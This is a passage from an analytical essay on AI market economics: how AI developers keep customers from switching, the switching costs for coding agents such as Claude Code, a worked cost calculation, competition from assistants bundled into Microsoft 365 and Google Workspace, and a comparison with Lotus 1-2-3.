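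Some companies have left Claude. Taboga cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But Lindy used Claude inside its own AI assistant, so its customers could keep the same product when the model changed. Cursor did something similar when it built its own model on Kimi K2.5. Both cases support the idea that the company with the product keeps the customer, but they provide little evidence about how readily a company would give up Claude Code.

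The evidence is weakest for ecosystem protection, in which other developers build on a product and so attract more users to it. OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT failed, and Narayanan and Kapur consider Claude's plugins too thin to keep users from leaving. AI companies might also improve their models by training on customers' private data, but most customers have so far refused.

Evans gives reasons to think an ecosystem will be hard to build. A company that wants its service to appear in both ChatGPT and Gemini can write for both with much less work than making separate iPhone and Android apps. It may also prefer to appear in neither. The grocery service Instacart makes all its profit from advertisements, so it would earn less if customers ordered through an agent and never saw its app.

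Multi-year contracts, prepaid credits and discounts for committed spending can help AI companies keep customers from leaving. AI companies already use some of these, but they have not secured most of Anthropic's revenue, nearly four-fifths of which comes from customers who pay by usage. Large customers are also familiar with these terms from buying other software, and before signing they can insist on the right to take their data elsewhere.

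The evidence for behavioural protection is stronger, at least among consumers. The GPT-4o protest showed that users can become attached to a model. At work, staff learn how one agent works and may lose the skill to do the job without an agent. Only their knowledge of that particular agent protects its price, because losing the skill makes a company dependent on AI in general, and a rival agent would serve it just as well.

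Pricing, the last of the five, is a way to profit from a customer who is already locked in. The seller would charge for a result, such as a resolved customer complaint, instead of for tokens. Narayanan and Kapur don't expect this soon, because both sides could cheat. If the fee is per complaint, customers have a reason to combine three problems into one complaint, and the seller has a reason to close complaints without solving them. Meta's plan for Muse avoids much of this problem, because a completed purchase is easy to count, but it is too early to know what Meta will earn from it.

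### Moving to another agent

Open standards already reduce the work of switching products. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools and data, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. A company that builds an MCP connection to its customer records can use it with any agent that supports the standard. Logins and access policies don't transfer, so security staff still have to approve the new product. Claude Code and Codex both read a project's standing instructions from plain text files, which a programmer can copy and adapt in minutes.

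Programmers can also run other companies' models inside Claude Code, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have all offered APIs that accept requests in Anthropic's format. Anthropic then keeps a user but earns nothing from the tokens. A popular product therefore protects Anthropic's revenue only if it works noticeably better with Claude or if Anthropic limits which models it can run. Nathan Lambert expects the leading developers to let their API businesses decline to protect their more profitable products, a forecast that Narayanan and Kapur describe as sharper than their own.

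Coding agents can do some of the work of switching to a competing agent, such as translating instructions, rebuilding connections and rewriting scripts that depended on the old one. Evans asks what would tie a developer to one company's standard when an AI can write the code for the other. Agents could also make older software easier to leave. In the earlier example of a company leaving Excel, cutting the time to rewrite its macros from 500 hours to 50 would shorten the payback time from 4.3 years to 2.8.

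But even a small switching cost can protect a product if its rivals' advantages don't last. Suppose a company has 50 programmers whose time costs $100 an hour. Each would need four hours to get used to a new agent, and connecting and approving the agent would take another 100 hours.

switching cost = (50 × 4 + 100) × $100 = $30,000

If the new agent saves each programmer one more hour a month than the old one, the company gains $5,000 a month and recovers the cost of switching in six months. But a new model has taken the lead on one popular leaderboard about every two months. If the company expects its current supplier to catch up within two months, it would gain only $10,000 by switching, which is less than the cost, so it should stay. On OpenRouter, where switching costs almost nothing, the same temporary advantage would be enough for the customer to switch.

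A rival would need a very low price to have the same effect. If both agents were equally good and the old one cost $100 a month per programmer, a rival at half the price would save the company $2,500 a month, and the company would take a year to recover the cost of switching.

The company could also pay for a second agent for five of its programmers, keep both sets of instructions up to date, and move everyone once the second agent had been better for long enough. That would cost little and make its threat to switch more believable when it next negotiated a price.

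### The threat from Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace

Anthropic and OpenAI also have to sell to companies that already have an AI assistant. Microsoft includes Copilot features in Microsoft 365, and Google includes Gemini in Workspace. Once a company has paid for the bundle, using the included assistant seems to cost nothing extra, and Microsoft's sales staff can add AI to a contract the customer was already going to renew. An independent developer has to persuade the company to approve a new supplier and a new expense. Independent developers also often rent their computers from these same rivals.

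A customer in this position compares the full price of a separate assistant with its extra benefit. If ChatGPT costs $20 a month and an employee's time costs $40 an hour, ChatGPT has to save that employee half an hour a month more than Copilot or Gemini does. It could easily do so for a programmer or analyst who uses it all day, but not for the many employees of large companies who would only use it to summarise two emails a week. The independent companies are therefore likely to lose light users to bundled assistants first, as Microsoft did to free office software.

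Microsoft's results suggest that it has not yet won this contest. One sign is that Copilot's app audience in America has shrunk, although employees may prefer to use Copilot inside Word and Excel. OpenAI has responded by assembling its own bundle. In September 2026 it launched more than twenty products, including a possible competitor to Google Workspace (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). Like the free office suites, that competitor will have to replace much more than documents and spreadsheets.

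Claude Code is less exposed to this kind of bundling, because programmers use it heavily and can measure what it does for them. It therefore fits the spreadsheet market better than the browser market, and its closest match is Lotus 1-2-3. Customers pay a substantial price for Claude Code, and they build up instructions, connections and habits that they would have to rebuild elsewhere. Lotus had similar protection and kept its price for most of a decade, but it lost its customers when the move to Windows meant they had to start again even if they stayed with Lotus.

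The main objection to this comparison is that much of a customer's work with Claude Code is portable. Lotus used copyright law to stop rivals from copying the menus that its users' macros depended on. Anthropic, by contrast, published its connection standard for anyone to use, and its customers own their code. New kinds of agent also appear far more often than new operating systems did. If each one makes customers set up their tools again, Anthropic will have to win them back with a better product every year or two.
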